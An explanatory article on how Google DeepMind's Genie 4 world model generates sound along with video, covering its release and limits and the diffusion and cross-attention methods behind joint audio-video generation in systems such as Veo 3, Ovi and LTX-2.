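# Native audio generation in Google DeepMind's Genie 4 world model

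## What is Genie 4, and what sound does it generate?

Genie 4 is an AI model from Google DeepMind that generates a virtual world a person can move through and change while it is running. The person starts with a written description, a picture or both, moves with keyboard and mouse, and can type further instructions, for instance to change the weather or add a character. It is the first Genie model to generate sound as well as video, and the sound consists of background noise, music and speech. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the model on 27 October 2026 as an interactive simulation with native audio, which means that the model generates the sound itself along with the picture, rather than a separate system adding it afterwards.

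### World models, video generators and game engines

Genie 4 belongs to a class of systems that researchers call world models. A world model predicts how an environment changes over time in response to actions. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, define the term in nearly the same way, and their definition contains two separate jobs. The model has to work out what the environment does when nobody interferes: a river keeps flowing, a crowd keeps murmuring. It also has to work out what difference the user makes, as when the user walks to the bank and the water fills more of the view. In symbols, the model estimates

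p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

where xₜ is what the user perceives at moment t and aₜ is what the user does at that moment. The expression stands for the probability of each possible next moment, given everything perceived and done so far. In the earlier Genie models x was a picture. In Genie 4 it is a picture and a slice of sound.

A video generator, by contrast, produces a finished clip, even when its output looks the same on a screen. Google's developer guide *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* describes one such generator, which lets a user edit an existing clip by asking for changes in conversation while the model preserves the rest of the video. Because the whole clip is complete before anyone watches it, a video generator can also arrange the beginning to suit the end. If a door slams in the fourth second, footsteps can approach it from the first. A world model cannot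 do this because the user has not yet decided whether to go near the door.

Game engines, the software under most video games, also respond to the user, but they do so with stored objects and rules. A designer stores a door as a shape at certain coordinates, writes a rule for how it swings, and attaches a recording of a creak. When the rule fires, the engine plays the recording, louder or softer according to distance. The door's position and creak stay the same from one day to the next. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Google's blog and two technology outlets, Genie 4 instead generates each frame from a rolling window and builds no lasting three-dimensional objects. When a session ends, the user cannot return to that world.

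In *Genie 2*, the programmer and writer Willison (2024) called an earlier Genie "effectively a game engine driven entirely by generative AI". This describes the experience of using it well, but not how it works, as his comparison with Oasis shows. Oasis, an imitation of the game Minecraft from the companies Decart and Etched, generated each frame from the one before. When a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model replaced the existing world with a new one. Game engines don't fail this way because they keep the landscape in memory even when it is off screen.

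The same difference applies to sound. In a game, developers record a door's creak in advance and program it to play when the door moves. A model with native audio must generate the creak as a new sound wave as the door moves, and only its training makes the sound fit the door.

### The silent models

The first Genie, released in early 2024, generated two-dimensional interactive environments, according to Wikipedia's *Genie (world model)*. That December, Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, which turned a single image into a playable three-dimensional world. The lab saw it as an unlimited source of training environments for AI agents. Genie 2 could remember some of what had passed out of view, but its resolution was only 360p. Its worlds could theoretically last up to 60 seconds but often began to go wrong well before that, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3*.

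Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, announced the next model in August 2025. Genie 3 ran at 720p and 24 frames a second, and its worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. Users could also type an instruction during a session to change the world, a feature DeepMind calls promptable world events. The public could first try the model on 29 January 2026, when Google opened Project Genie, its app for creating and exploring Genie worlds, to adults in the United States who subscribe to Google AI Ultra, the company's top paid plan. None of these models generated audio. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, describes Genie 4 as the first Google world model that can.

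Genie 4 has the same stated resolution and frame rate as Genie 3, 720p at 24 frames per second. *空气动力学、碰撞都能模拟* (2026), a report on the launch by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, lists the additions as native audio, live dialogue between characters, and step-by-step reasoning and scene control from Google's Gemini models. It also describes more realistic scenes and more natural human movement than Genie 3 produced from the same prompts.

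### Release and access

Google released Genie 4 in stages. At the announcement on 27 October, only selected outside users, called trusted testers, could run it. On 18 November, Google opened it to eligible AI Ultra subscribers through Project Genie (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Members of the cheaper AI Pro plan could join a waiting list, according to *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (overfeed.news, 2026), a summary of Google's post.

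A day later, Google published *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026), which announced access for outside programmers. An API, or application programming interface, lets a developer's own software call the model, so from 19 November other companies could put Genie 4's worlds inside their own products. Developers can also try it in Google AI Studio, a website for experimenting with the company's models. 凤凰网 reports that there is no free tier, and that the three paid tiers allow 2, 5 and 10 sessions at once and 50, 250 and 1,000 requests a day. Google runs the service only from data centres in the United States, which affects response times for users elsewhere.

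In *To musíte vyzkoušet*, published on 22 November, the Czech journalist Kárník (2026) also described the release as producing 720p video at 24 frames a second, with sound. In early December, Google DeepMind still listed Project Genie, the Gemini API and AI Studio as the ways to access the model.

### The output format

Genie 4 generates 720p video at 24 frames per second, with stereo sound. The picture is always 16:9. Developers cannot switch it to portrait or change the frame rate, 凤凰网 reports. Stereo matters more in an interactive world than in a video clip because the user can turn around. If a train is to the user's left and the user turns to face it, its noise should move to the center. Having separate left and right channels makes this possible but does not guarantee that the sound will move correctly.

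Accounts differ on how long a scene lasts. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, and Kanchwala (2026) gives the same figure in *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*. But Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, lists limited duration among the model's weaknesses and puts continuous interaction at "around a minute". The longer figure may describe how long a scene can stay consistent, and the shorter one how long a session currently runs, but DeepMind does not explain the difference on that page.

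Sources also differ on Genie 3's limit. Gangwar says two minutes is double that limit, which matches the 60-second sessions that Project Genie used to allow but not the "few minutes" that Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced in 2025. On the day Genie 4 reached subscribers, Google lengthened Genie 3 sessions in Project Genie to three minutes, as overfeed.news notes. By any of these figures, Project Genie users can now stay longer in a silent world than in one with sound. Two minutes is best treated as an upper bound for Genie 4.

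Google DeepMind acknowledges that visual details and object permanence can drift within that span, more so as the simulation continues, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around. Drift is the gradual loss of consistency as a model builds on its own earlier output. DeepMind describes it only for visuals, but there is no obvious reason it wouldn't also affect a voice or a melody.

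### Ambient sound, music and dialogue

Reports of the launch divide the sound into ambient sound, music and dialogue. The best evidence of what Google means by each is the demonstrations on its product page, which includes the written prompts behind the recordings. The prompts record what someone asked for, which may differ from what the model generated. DeepMind also chose and shortened the recordings, although it states that all of them come from live sessions.

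The example prompts cover ambient sound most fully. One puts the user on the back of a racing dragon and specifies heavy wingbeats, roaring wind, a distant volcanic rumble and crackling embers. Another describes an underwater scene with axolotls, a kind of salamander, and includes bubbling, gentle currents and a muffled resonance that reflects how water changes sound. A third, set in a room crammed with porcelain animals, includes details as small as the dry rub of fingers on a wooden wand and the faint ringing of china. A fourth specifies natural traffic noise and footsteps for a city street that must look drawn throughout, so the sound does not have to match the visual style.

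These prompts mix continuous sounds, such as wind and traffic, with sounds tied to visible events, such as a footstep or a clink. A listener would notice a timing error of a fifth of a second in the event sounds but not in the continuous ones. 凤凰网 puts the event sounds in a separate category, sound effects, while the threefold division counts them as ambient sound.

According to Gangwar, Google says the model adds ambient sound automatically, even when the prompt doesn't describe background noise. Two of the worlds in Google DeepMind's section on sound show a crowded Japanese railway platform in the 1980s and a young couple on a motorcycle near Hong Kong at dawn. Their prompts describe light, film grain and composition in great detail but don't mention sound. The model must therefore have inferred any sound in those recordings from the scene or taken it from an instruction typed later. DeepMind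 advises users to start with one description and then shape events, camera angles and sound with short live prompts.

There is less evidence about music. 智东西 and Kanchwala both list it among the things Genie 4 generates, but only one prompt on the product page includes any. It describes a man in a loose brown suit playing a saxophone on a platform floating in a misty lake, with natural finger movements and breathing, while the camera glides freely over the water. The prompt rules out background music except from instruments present in the scene, which excludes a score that only the audience would hear. The saxophone is harder to get right than a score, because its notes have to match the player's finger movements, while a score mainly has to fit the mood. The exclusion suggests, though it does not prove, that the model may add a score unprompted.

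Dialogue does the most to set Genie 4 apart from a silent world with a soundtrack. According to Gangwar, the model generates human speech that adapts as the scene changes, and users can have characters talk to each other or react to what happens around them. Google DeepMind also advertises characters who can speak directly with the user. In the demonstrations, users steer by keyboard, mouse and text. 凤凰网 reports that the model does not yet accept live audio or video as input, so users have to type their side of a conversation.

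None of the prompts on the product page contains scripted dialogue. If characters speak in those worlds, their words must come from a later instruction, from Genie 4 itself, or from the guiding agent. The guiding agent is the Gemini model that monitors the scene while Genie 4 runs and steers it with text.

DeepMind lists audio accuracy, which applies to all three kinds of sound, among Genie 4's limitations and calls it an area of ongoing research and improvement. It does not specify the errors, which could include the wrong sound for an object, the right sound at the wrong moment, garbled words, or a voice that does not suit the speaker.

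### What "first" means

DeepMind calls Genie 4 its first real-time world model to generate audio natively. "Real-time" means that the model takes no more than a second to generate a second of the world. "World model" excludes video generators, which matters because Google's Veo already generated video with audio, according to DeepMind's list of models on the site where Hadsell and colleagues published their announcement. "Natively" means that Genie 4 generates the sound itself, rather than another system adding a soundtrack to a silent world.

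The word "its" limits the comparison to DeepMind's own models, and on that reading the claim is easy to accept, since Genie 1, 2 and 3 were silent. DeepMind made a broader claim in NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, the summary of a keynote talk, where its researchers called Genie 3 the first foundation world model to allow real-time interaction at 720p and a steady 24 frames a second, with no "our" before "first". The narrower claim about sound would be true even if another laboratory had generated it earlier, though it isn't evidence that one did.

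### What Google has not explained

Google has described Genie 4's output in far more detail than how the model produces it. The table lists statements from the company and from reports on its documents, alongside the questions that Google DeepMind doesn't answer on the product page.

| Subject | Stated | Unanswered on the product page |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Genie 4 builds on the Gemini family; Gemini Omni "anchors" appearance and behaviour | Type and size of network; whether one network generates both picture and sound |
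| Audio training data | Nothing | Sources, quantity, languages; whose voices the model learned from |
| Sound format | Stereo | Sampling rate; audio codec |
| Quality of sound | Accuracy needs more research | Test scores, listening studies, comparisons with other systems |
| Voices | Characters talk to each other and to the user | Range of voices and languages; how the model picks a voice for a face |

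The word "anchors" in DeepMind's sentence in the first row could mean that Genie 4 is a modified copy of Gemini Omni, that it learned from video Omni generated, or that it uses Omni while running. Each would explain the source of its sound differently. The most specific hint about the mechanism is 凤凰网's second-hand report of a rolling window.

Two other kinds of document could fill some of the gaps. One is a model card, a short public summary of a model's nature, limits and test results. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) states that Imagen 4, an image generator, is a latent diffusion model, and this kind of fact is missing for Genie 4. DeepMind mentions no model card on the Genie 4 page, though one may exist elsewhere. The other is an implementation guide for developers, which the outlet Unite.AI cites for response times. Such a guide could well include technical figures like the sampling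 rate, so the absence of that figure from the product page is weak evidence that Google is keeping it secret. The lack of information about training data and evaluation is harder to explain this way, since the page has sections on limitations and responsibility where either could have been covered.

### Frames, samples and latents

A few basic ideas, explained with small numbers, make it easier to follow how a model like Genie 4 works. Except where a product is named, the figures below are illustrative and are not Genie 4's own.

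A frame is one still picture in a moving sequence. At 720p with a 16:9 aspect ratio, it is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, or 921,600 pixels. Each pixel takes three numbers, for red, green and blue, so one frame takes about 2.8 million numbers. At 24 frames per second, one second of video takes about 66 million numbers, and each frame stays on screen for roughly 42 milliseconds.

Sound is a continuous vibration of the air, which a computer stores by measuring the height of the wave at regular intervals. Each measurement is a sample, and the number of samples per second is the sampling rate. Gemini Live, a conversational service separate from Genie 4, outputs 24,000 samples per second, according to Google Cloud's guide *Send audio and video streams*. Each sample has 16 bits, enough to distinguish 65,536 heights. If Genie 4 used the same rate, each video frame would have exactly 1,000 samples,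 or 2,000 in stereo.

The sampling rate also limits the highest frequency a recording can carry, which is half the rate. At 24,000 samples a second, the limit is 12,000 vibrations a second, which is plenty for understanding speech. Young people with good hearing can hear up to about 20,000, so they would miss some of a cymbal's highest frequencies. The sampling rate missing from Google's description therefore matters somewhat in practice for a model that generates music as well as voices.

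Stereo sound at this rate takes 48,000 numbers a second, while the picture takes 66 million. Timing errors are much more noticeable in sound, though. Few viewers will notice if one frame freezes for an extra 42 milliseconds, but nearly everyone will notice if a held saxophone note drops out for that long.

Generating 66 million numbers a second directly would be wasteful, because neighbouring pixels mostly resemble each other. Many models therefore work on latents, which are compressed numerical representations of picture or sound, and decode them into pixels or a sound wave at the end. Suppose an encoder replaces every square of 8 by 8 pixels with 16 numbers. The 720p frame becomes a grid of 160 by 90 cells, or 230,400 numbers, a twelfth of the original. The model generates this smaller grid, and a decoder converts it into the full picture. But the decoder can only restore the kinds of detail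 it learned in training, which is one reason small lettering comes out badly in many generated pictures.

An audio codec is a pair of networks. One compresses a waveform into latents or tokens, and the other rebuilds the waveform from them. For example, a codec might divide sound into 20-millisecond slices, or 50 per second. At 24,000 samples per second, each slice covers 480 samples. The encoder can describe a slice with a list of continuous numbers, called a latent. Or it can pick the closest matches from fixed catalogues of sound patterns and keep only their catalogue numbers, called tokens. With eight catalogues of 1,024 entries, each choice takes 10 bits, so a slice takes 80 bits and a second takes 4,000. That is 96 times smaller than the raw samples, which take 384,000 bits per second for one channel. Tokens suit models built like text generators, which choose the next item from a list.

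Fifty slices of audio per second do not divide evenly among 24 frames, which is slightly awkward for any system that generates sound with pictures. Each frame gets a little over two slices, and the boundaries line up only every half second.

### Diffusion, autoregressive generation and latency

Diffusion generates new data by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. For example, suppose the right value for one cell of a latent is 0.8, and the random starting value is −1.2. In one common version, designers train a network on mixtures of clean data and noise until it can estimate the change needed to get from the noise to the clean value, here +2.0. The model then makes a quarter of that change at each step: −0.7, −0.2, 0.3, 0.8. A real network can only estimate this change, and its first estimates are vague. It makes a new estimate at every step, for all the cells together, based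 on the prompt and the current values of the other cells. A model can generate latents for sound in the same way as latents for picture.

Each step requires a full run of the network. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, four steps take 40, which just fits within the 42 milliseconds that a frame lasts. Fifty steps would take half a second, about twelve times the length of a frame. A video generator can use fifty steps because nobody interacts with the clip while it is being generated. A world model that responds in real time must use fewer steps, generate several frames together, or run on faster hardware.

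Autoregressive models generate output in order, conditioning each new piece on the pieces before it. Chatbots write text this way, one word fragment at a time. Oasis generated its Minecraft scenes frame by frame, and any model that has to wait for the user's next move also generates in order. This method combines easily with diffusion. The model generates the pieces in sequence and denoises each one in a few steps.

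The generated world can drift because the model can only use a limited window of past output. For example, if the window held 240 frames, or ten seconds, the model would generate frame 241 from frames 1 to 240 and the user's latest action, then frame 242 from frames 2 to 241. If frame 1 held the only view of a red door, the window would no longer show that the door was red, and a user who turned back might find it green. Voices can change for the same reason. If a character stays silent for longer than the window, she may sound like somebody else when she next speaks, unless the model keeps some other record of her voice. Drift also comes from accumulated errors, because the model builds on its own slightly faulty output.

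Latency is the delay between a user's action and the first picture or sound that reflects it. It is different from frame rate. A model can deliver a steady 24 frames a second and still show the result of a key press half a second, or twelve frames, late. Genie 4's latency under keyboard control is about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a good connection, according to figures that 凤凰网 repeats from Unite.AI. The lower figure equals about five frames or, at Gemini Live's sampling rate, 4,800 audio samples in each channel. With that delay, a user who kicks a bottle hears those 4,800 samples before any sound the model generates for the kick.

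## How can one model generate picture and sound together?

A system can produce video with sound in two stages, making the picture first and then a soundtrack conditioned on it, or jointly, making both in one process in which each can influence the other. Google's descriptions of Genie 4 do not make clear which method it uses. But Google has described joint generation in Veo 3, an earlier video generator, and other developers have published complete designs.

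Let v be the picture and a the audio (in the formula for world models above, a stood for the user's action). Two-stage generation draws v from p(v), the probability of each possible sequence of pictures. It then draws a from p(a | v), the probability of each possible soundtrack for that sequence. Joint generation draws v and a together from p(v, a). All three probabilities also depend on the prompt, which the formulas leave out.

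### The chain rule

In principle, two stages can represent any relationship between picture and sound. The chain rule of probability states that

p(v, a) = p(v) · p(a | v)

for any pair of variables, however closely they depend on each other. Suppose the viewer of a scene sits at a bar while the bartender faces the shelves with his back turned. In half of all such clips, a glass falls and breaks behind the viewer, out of sight. The bartender turns round in 90% of the clips with a breaking glass and in 10% of the others.

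| | Bartender turns | Bartender keeps working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass breaks | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| No glass breaks | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A joint generator picks one of the four combinations with these probabilities. A two-stage generator starts with the picture, in which the bartender turns with probability 0.50. It then adds the sound of breaking glass with probability 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 if he turns and 0.1 if he keeps working. The chance of a turn together with breaking glass is therefore 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45, as in the table, and the other three combinations also match. The two-stage generator produces the right mixture of clips even though, in the real world, the breaking glass comes first and causes the turn.

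*LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Lightricks about its open audio-video generator, calls two-stage pipelines "inherently suboptimal" because they fail to model the full joint distribution. This is too strong as a statement about probability. To match the table, a silent video generator has to make the bartender turn for no visible reason in half of its clips, and the sound model has to recognise what such a turn means. Real models only approximate both, so the criticism is fair for the pipelines that people actually build.

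### What two stages lose in practice

Google DeepMind's video-to-audio system of June 2024 added sound in a separate second stage. It compressed a finished silent video, then used diffusion to generate a soundtrack guided by the picture and an optional text prompt. DeepMind acknowledged at the time that the generated speech often failed to match the characters' lips, because the video generator could draw the lips without access to the script.

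MMAudio, a research system from 2025, also adds sound to a finished video. Low, Wang and Katyal (2025) describe it in *Ovi* as one network that processes text, sound and picture together but needs an extra module to keep the sound in time with the picture. The phrase "joint training" in the MMAudio paper's title can mislead, because the network learns from several kinds of data at once but generates only the sound when it runs, leaving the video unchanged.

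Low and colleagues also describe two older systems that show how many extra components this approach can require. Diff-Foley, from 2023, used a separate classifier during generation to help align the sound with the picture. SVA, from 2024, gave a language model a single frame of the video, which contains little information about when anything happens. The language model wrote descriptions of suitable sound effects and music, two more models generated the audio, and a final step mixed it.

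In all these systems, the picture cannot respond to the sound. If MMAudio adds a thunderclap, the people in the video won't react to it. Lips have the same problem, because the exact shape of a mouth depends on the words. Starting with the sound helps with lips, and some systems animate a face to fit a recording. But neither order suits both speech and surrounding sounds, because, as HaCohen and colleagues point out, the echo of a room and the noise of objects in it depend on what the scene looks like.

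Sounds from outside the picture are a different problem. When a dog barks on screen, the picture narrows the possible sounds to a few. But a street with nothing moving in view could have a train, a radio or a quarrel around the corner. The correct p(a | v) then spreads over many soundtracks, and the picture gives the sound model little information for choosing among them unless the prompt mentions the source. This may not matter in a short clip, where any plausible sound will do. It matters more if the viewer can walk around the corner, because the picture model may draw an empty street where the sound model put a train.

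A second model also adds delay. Suppose a frame takes 35 milliseconds to generate and its sound takes another 20. The pair is ready after 55 milliseconds, but at 24 frames a second each frame lasts only 42. A second processor could generate the sound while the first starts on the next frame, which would restore the frame rate but not remove the extra 20 milliseconds. The delay grows if the sound model needs later frames. At the bar, the glass breaks before the bartender turns, so a model that infers the crash from the turn can't generate the sound until the frames showing the turn are ready.

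Generating picture and sound in two stages also has advantages. Developers can reuse a good silent video generator, train the sound model on recordings that have no pictures, and replace a soundtrack without changing the video. A specialised sound model may also produce better sound. Low and colleagues report a test of sound generated from text alone, scored by distance from real recordings. The large version of MMAudio scored 15.04, better than the 18.03 scored by the audio half of their own joint system.

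### Joint diffusion in Veo 3

Veo 3 generates video with sound from a text prompt. Google's 2025 *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes the mechanism in only a few sentences. Google applies one diffusion process jointly to the video and audio latents.

**Encoding.** One encoder turns training videos into latents, and another does the same for their soundtracks. Video latents have positions in space and time, while audio latents have positions only in time.

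During training, Google adds random noise to both the picture and sound latents. The model starts a new clip from pure noise because it has no existing picture or sound to encode.

**Denoising.** A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, removes the noise over repeated passes. The picture and sound are both unfinished during these passes, so each can change to fit the other. In a two-stage system, the picture is final before sound generation begins.

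Once the latents are denoised, two separate decoders turn them into video frames and a sound wave. An error in one decoder doesn't affect the other's output. For example, a poor audio decoder can muffle a voice even if the latents match the lip movements perfectly.

Google does not give the size of the network, the equation it used in training, or the way information passes between picture and sound inside the transformer. The open systems described below pass this information through attention, in which the network computes a query for each piece of data, and a key and a value for each piece it could draw on. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted average of the values to the original piece.

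Suppose a slice of sound has a score of 2 with the region of the picture that shows a mouth, and scores of 0 with the regions that show a wall and a lamp. The standard conversion raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 1 and 1. It then divides each result by their sum to get weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the slice draws mostly on the mouth region. Researchers call this process cross-attention when the queries come from the sound and the keys and values come from the picture, or the reverse. A network with cross-attention in both directions can adjust the sound and the picture to fit each other.

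### The training objective

Low and colleagues publish a training objective for Ovi, their open system. Veo 3 may use a different one, but Ovi's shows how joint diffusion can work. Let v and a now stand for latents. For each training clip, the developers mix noise into both:

vₜ = (1 − t) · v₀ + t · v₁

aₜ = (1 − t) · a₀ + t · a₁

They then train the model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

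L = λᵥ · E‖f(vₜ, aₜ, t, c) − (v₁ − v₀)‖² + λₐ · E‖g(aₜ, vₜ, t, c) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

The symbols have these meanings:

- v₁ and a₁ are the clean latents of a real video and its real soundtrack.
- v₀ and a₀ are random noise, drawn separately for picture and sound.
- t is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how clean the mixture is. At 0 it is pure noise and at 1 it is clean. It has nothing to do with time within the video. Picture and sound share the same t.
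- c is the text description of the clip.
- f and g are the picture and sound halves of the network. Each estimates the change that leads from noise to clean data, and each receives the noisy latents of both.
- v₁ − v₀ and a₁ − a₀ are the correct changes.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared error, summed over all the numbers in a latent.
- E is the average over clips, noise and values of t.
- λᵥ and λₐ set how much each half counts. Ovi uses 0.85 for picture and 0.15 for sound.

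The earlier diffusion example had a picture value of 0.8 and a noise value of −1.2, so the correct change is +2.0. Suppose a sound value in the same clip is −0.1 and its noise value is 0.5, which makes the correct change −0.6. At t = 0.25, the network receives −0.7 for the picture and 0.35 for the sound. If it estimates changes of +1.6 and −0.5, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01. The loss is 0.85 × 0.16 + 0.15 × 0.01, or about 0.14.

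This formula doesn't measure whether sound and picture are in time with each other. Ovi learns timing only because timing improves its estimates. Suppose a noisy soundtrack doesn't show whether a click falls in a certain slice, so the correct change is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Without the picture, the best estimate is 0, and the squared error is 1. If the noisy picture shows a finger flipping a switch at that moment, a network that uses this information can estimate +1, which reduces the error to 0. Over millions of clips, training strengthens the connections that help in this way. Connections that only repeat what the text contains don't reduce the error, so training doesn't favor them.

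Two-stage generation is almost a special case of the same mathematics. If the picture latents stay clean from the start and the model denoises only the sound latents, it becomes a video-to-audio model. *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026) presents an open audio-video generator trained in one framework to produce sound from picture, picture from sound, and both together. LTX-2 can also add sound to an existing video. A network built for joint generation can therefore still run in two stages, so its architecture alone doesn't show which method a product uses.

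### Ovi and LTX-2

Ovi has 11 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. It consists of two equal networks, one for picture and one for sound, each a stack of 30 blocks. Every block contains cross-attention in both directions, so the two networks exchange information 30 times in each denoising pass. Low and colleagues started from Wan2.2, a silent video generator with 5 billion parameters. They trained a sound network of the same shape from scratch on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, mostly speech. Then they joined the two and trained 5.7 billion of the parameters on videos with sound.

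The two networks divide time differently, so a five-second clip has 31 picture latents, each covering about four frames, but 157 sound latents. If Ovi numbered both sequences one by one, the 100th sound latent would be placed long after the last picture latent. Ovi therefore multiplies the positions of the sound latents by 31/157, or about 0.197, which puts the 100th beside the 20th picture latent. Low and colleagues show that without this correction, the positions of matching moments don't line up in cross-attention.

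Low and colleagues also filtered Ovi's training data, using an automatic detector to discard speech clips in which the lips and voice were out of sync. They report that even a small share of these clips harms lip synchronisation. This is a drawback of joint generation, which needs many videos whose original sound is relevant and accurately timed.

LTX-2 gives more of its capacity to picture than to sound. HaCohen and colleagues describe a picture stream of 14 billion parameters and a sound stream of 5 billion, although their conclusion gives 13 and 3 billion. The total of 19 billion in their speed test supports the larger pair. Each layer has cross-attention between the streams in both directions, and the only position information it uses is time. Each sound latent covers about a twenty-fifth of a second. At each stage of denoising, an additional control sets how much information each stream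 takes from the other, depending on how noisy the latents are.

*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) presents a newer system that follows the same broad plan, adding a sound stream trained from scratch to a trained video model. JavisDiT++, another open model, instead puts the picture and sound latents into a single sequence, so that one attention operation covers both. In both layouts, picture and sound can influence each other.

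LTX-2 also has a setting that strengthens the link between the streams while the model runs. At each denoising step, the model makes one estimate with information from the other stream and one without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = with + s · (with − without)

If the estimate is 2.0 with the picture and 1.8 without it, setting s = 3 gives 2.0 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.6. A similar term strengthens the effect of the text. HaCohen and colleagues observe that higher values of s improve both timing and the match in content, but they don't publish measurements for different values, so the size of the effect is unknown.

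Neither paper reports an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system, to measure how much cross-attention contributes to synchronisation. Ovi's only ablation compares two ways of encoding the text. Low and colleagues also asked 50 people to choose between clips from Ovi and from two other joint systems, JavisDiT and UniVerse-1, and people clearly preferred Ovi for sound, picture and synchronisation. The preference tests for LTX-2 include comparisons with Ovi, Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, which also generate sound with their video. These results show that some joint systems are better than others, but testing whether joint generation beats two stages would require a joint system and a two-stage system with similar size and training data.

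On one Nvidia H100 processor, LTX-2 needed 1.22 seconds per denoising step for 121 frames of 720p video with sound, while a silent 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 needed 22.30 seconds. This shows that a model can generate sound in the same pass without becoming slow, but it doesn't prove that joint generation is faster, because most of the gap probably comes from how strongly LTX-2 compresses its latents.

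### How much the streams influence each other

Two papers from autumn 2026 examine what trained joint models do with their connections. Both find less influence than the architecture allows.

Rahamim, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *All modalities are equal, but video is more equal*, compared the two directions of cross-attention. For each piece of sound, they mapped which regions of the picture it draws on and which match it most strongly in the other direction. Ideally, the two maps would agree, but in the models they studied, the maps from picture to sound were good and those from sound to picture were much weaker. The sound adapts to the picture but hardly affects it. This undermines one of the main arguments for joint generation, since a two-stage system can also fit its sound to the picture.

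Rahamim and colleagues then trained LTX-2 further, with an extra loss term that pulls the weaker map towards the stronger one. On 500 test prompts, LTX-2's desynchronisation score fell by about 6%, from 0.804 to 0.752. For JavisDiT++ it fell from 1.078 to 1.046, which is close to the uncertainty they report for each score. The connection from sound to picture therefore seems to have some effect on timing, but these results do not suggest that it is the main cause of timing errors.

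*Beyond Co-Generation* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether picture and sound match in content rather than timing. If a prompt asks for an electric guitar, the two can agree just because both follow the text. The researchers therefore also used vague prompts, such as a person playing a musical instrument, for which the picture might show a violin while the soundtrack contains a flute. They generated 100 clips per prompt with each of four open models: JavisDiT, JavisDiT++, LTX-2 and its successor LTX-2.3. Separate classifiers identified the instrument, animal or speaker in the picture and in the sound.

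Agreement dropped as the prompts became vaguer. To measure chance agreement, Jung and colleagues also paired each picture with the sound from a different run of the same prompt. This baseline is necessary because a model that nearly always generates guitars would often produce matching picture and sound even across separate runs. With the vaguest prompts, most of the models scored close to the baseline, so their pictures and sounds were almost independent. In the bar example, full independence would give each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, and the bartender would turn without a crash in a quarter of the clips instead of one in twenty.

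They also blocked the attention between picture and sound while the models ran. Agreement fell substantially in the two LTX models, slightly in JavisDiT and hardly at all in JavisDiT++. So although JavisDiT++ is designed to generate picture and sound jointly, it matches their content much as two separate generators with the same prompt would. A two-stage system should do better on this test, because its sound model starts from a finished picture of one particular instrument.

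The training objective may explain this. HaCohen and colleagues trained LTX-2 with captions that describe every meaningful action, appearance and sound in a clip. When the caption already mentions a violin, the sound stream gains little from using the picture to identify it. Captions rarely include the exact moment of each note, so the picture remains useful for timing. If this explanation is right, shorter captions in training would improve agreement on content. Google annotated Veo 3's training videos with captions at several levels of detail, which may help with this, but Jung and colleagues did not include Veo 3 among their four models.

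Jung and colleagues used additional training to improve the agreement between picture and sound in JavisDiT++ and LTX-2.3. They pushed each stream's internal representation towards descriptions of both the clip's picture and its sound, produced by separate, pretrained networks. The weak coordination is therefore at least partly a result of how developers train these models.

### The breaking glass in both designs

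Suppose the glass in the bar scene should break three seconds into the clip, and the bartender should start to turn 0.3 seconds later. The prompt describes both events but gives no times.

In a two-stage system, the video generator follows the prompt and makes the bartender turn, say at 3.3 seconds. No frame shows the glass, because it is behind the viewer. The sound model then receives the finished frames and the prompt, which mentions the breaking glass. It has to infer the time of the crash from the turn and place the sound slightly earlier, when nothing moves. A model that has learned to match sounds with visible movements may put the crash at 3.3 seconds instead, so that the bartender seems to turn before he could have heard it. If the prompt does not mention the glass, the bartender may never turn, and he will keep arranging bottles even if the sound model adds a crash.

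In a joint system, both the picture and the sound start as noise. After a few denoising steps, the sound latents around the third second might begin to resemble a sharp burst. Through cross-attention, this makes a reaction, such as someone turning, more likely in the picture latents just after it. As the turn becomes clearer, it makes the burst more likely and helps fix its timing. If the burst settles at 2.8 seconds, the turn can move as well. The visible room also affects the sound, since a crash echoes more in a tiled bar than in a carpeted room.

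That is how the design should work. But Rahamim and colleagues found that in LTX-2, sound influences the picture more weakly than the picture influences sound, so the turn would probably settle first and the crash would adapt to it. In practice, the joint system might then work much like a two-stage one, except that its picture can still change.

In a live world, the crash has to play at three seconds, before the model has generated the frames with the turn, so the model cannot infer the crash from the turn. Either the generated sound must influence later frames, or something outside the picture and sound, such as a text instruction, must arrange both events.

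One model can generate picture and sound together in real time. *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (September 2026), from the AI video company Runway, presents a world model that does this, with 720p video at 24 frames a second and audio at 48,000 samples a second. In its single transformer, each frame has tokens for video, audio and text, and all of them can draw on the tokens of recent frames. The sound of a crash in one frame can therefore influence the picture in the next. Runway released the model almost two months before Google announced Genie 4, so the approach was already available, but that isn't evidence that Google used it.

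### What Google's wording establishes about Genie 4

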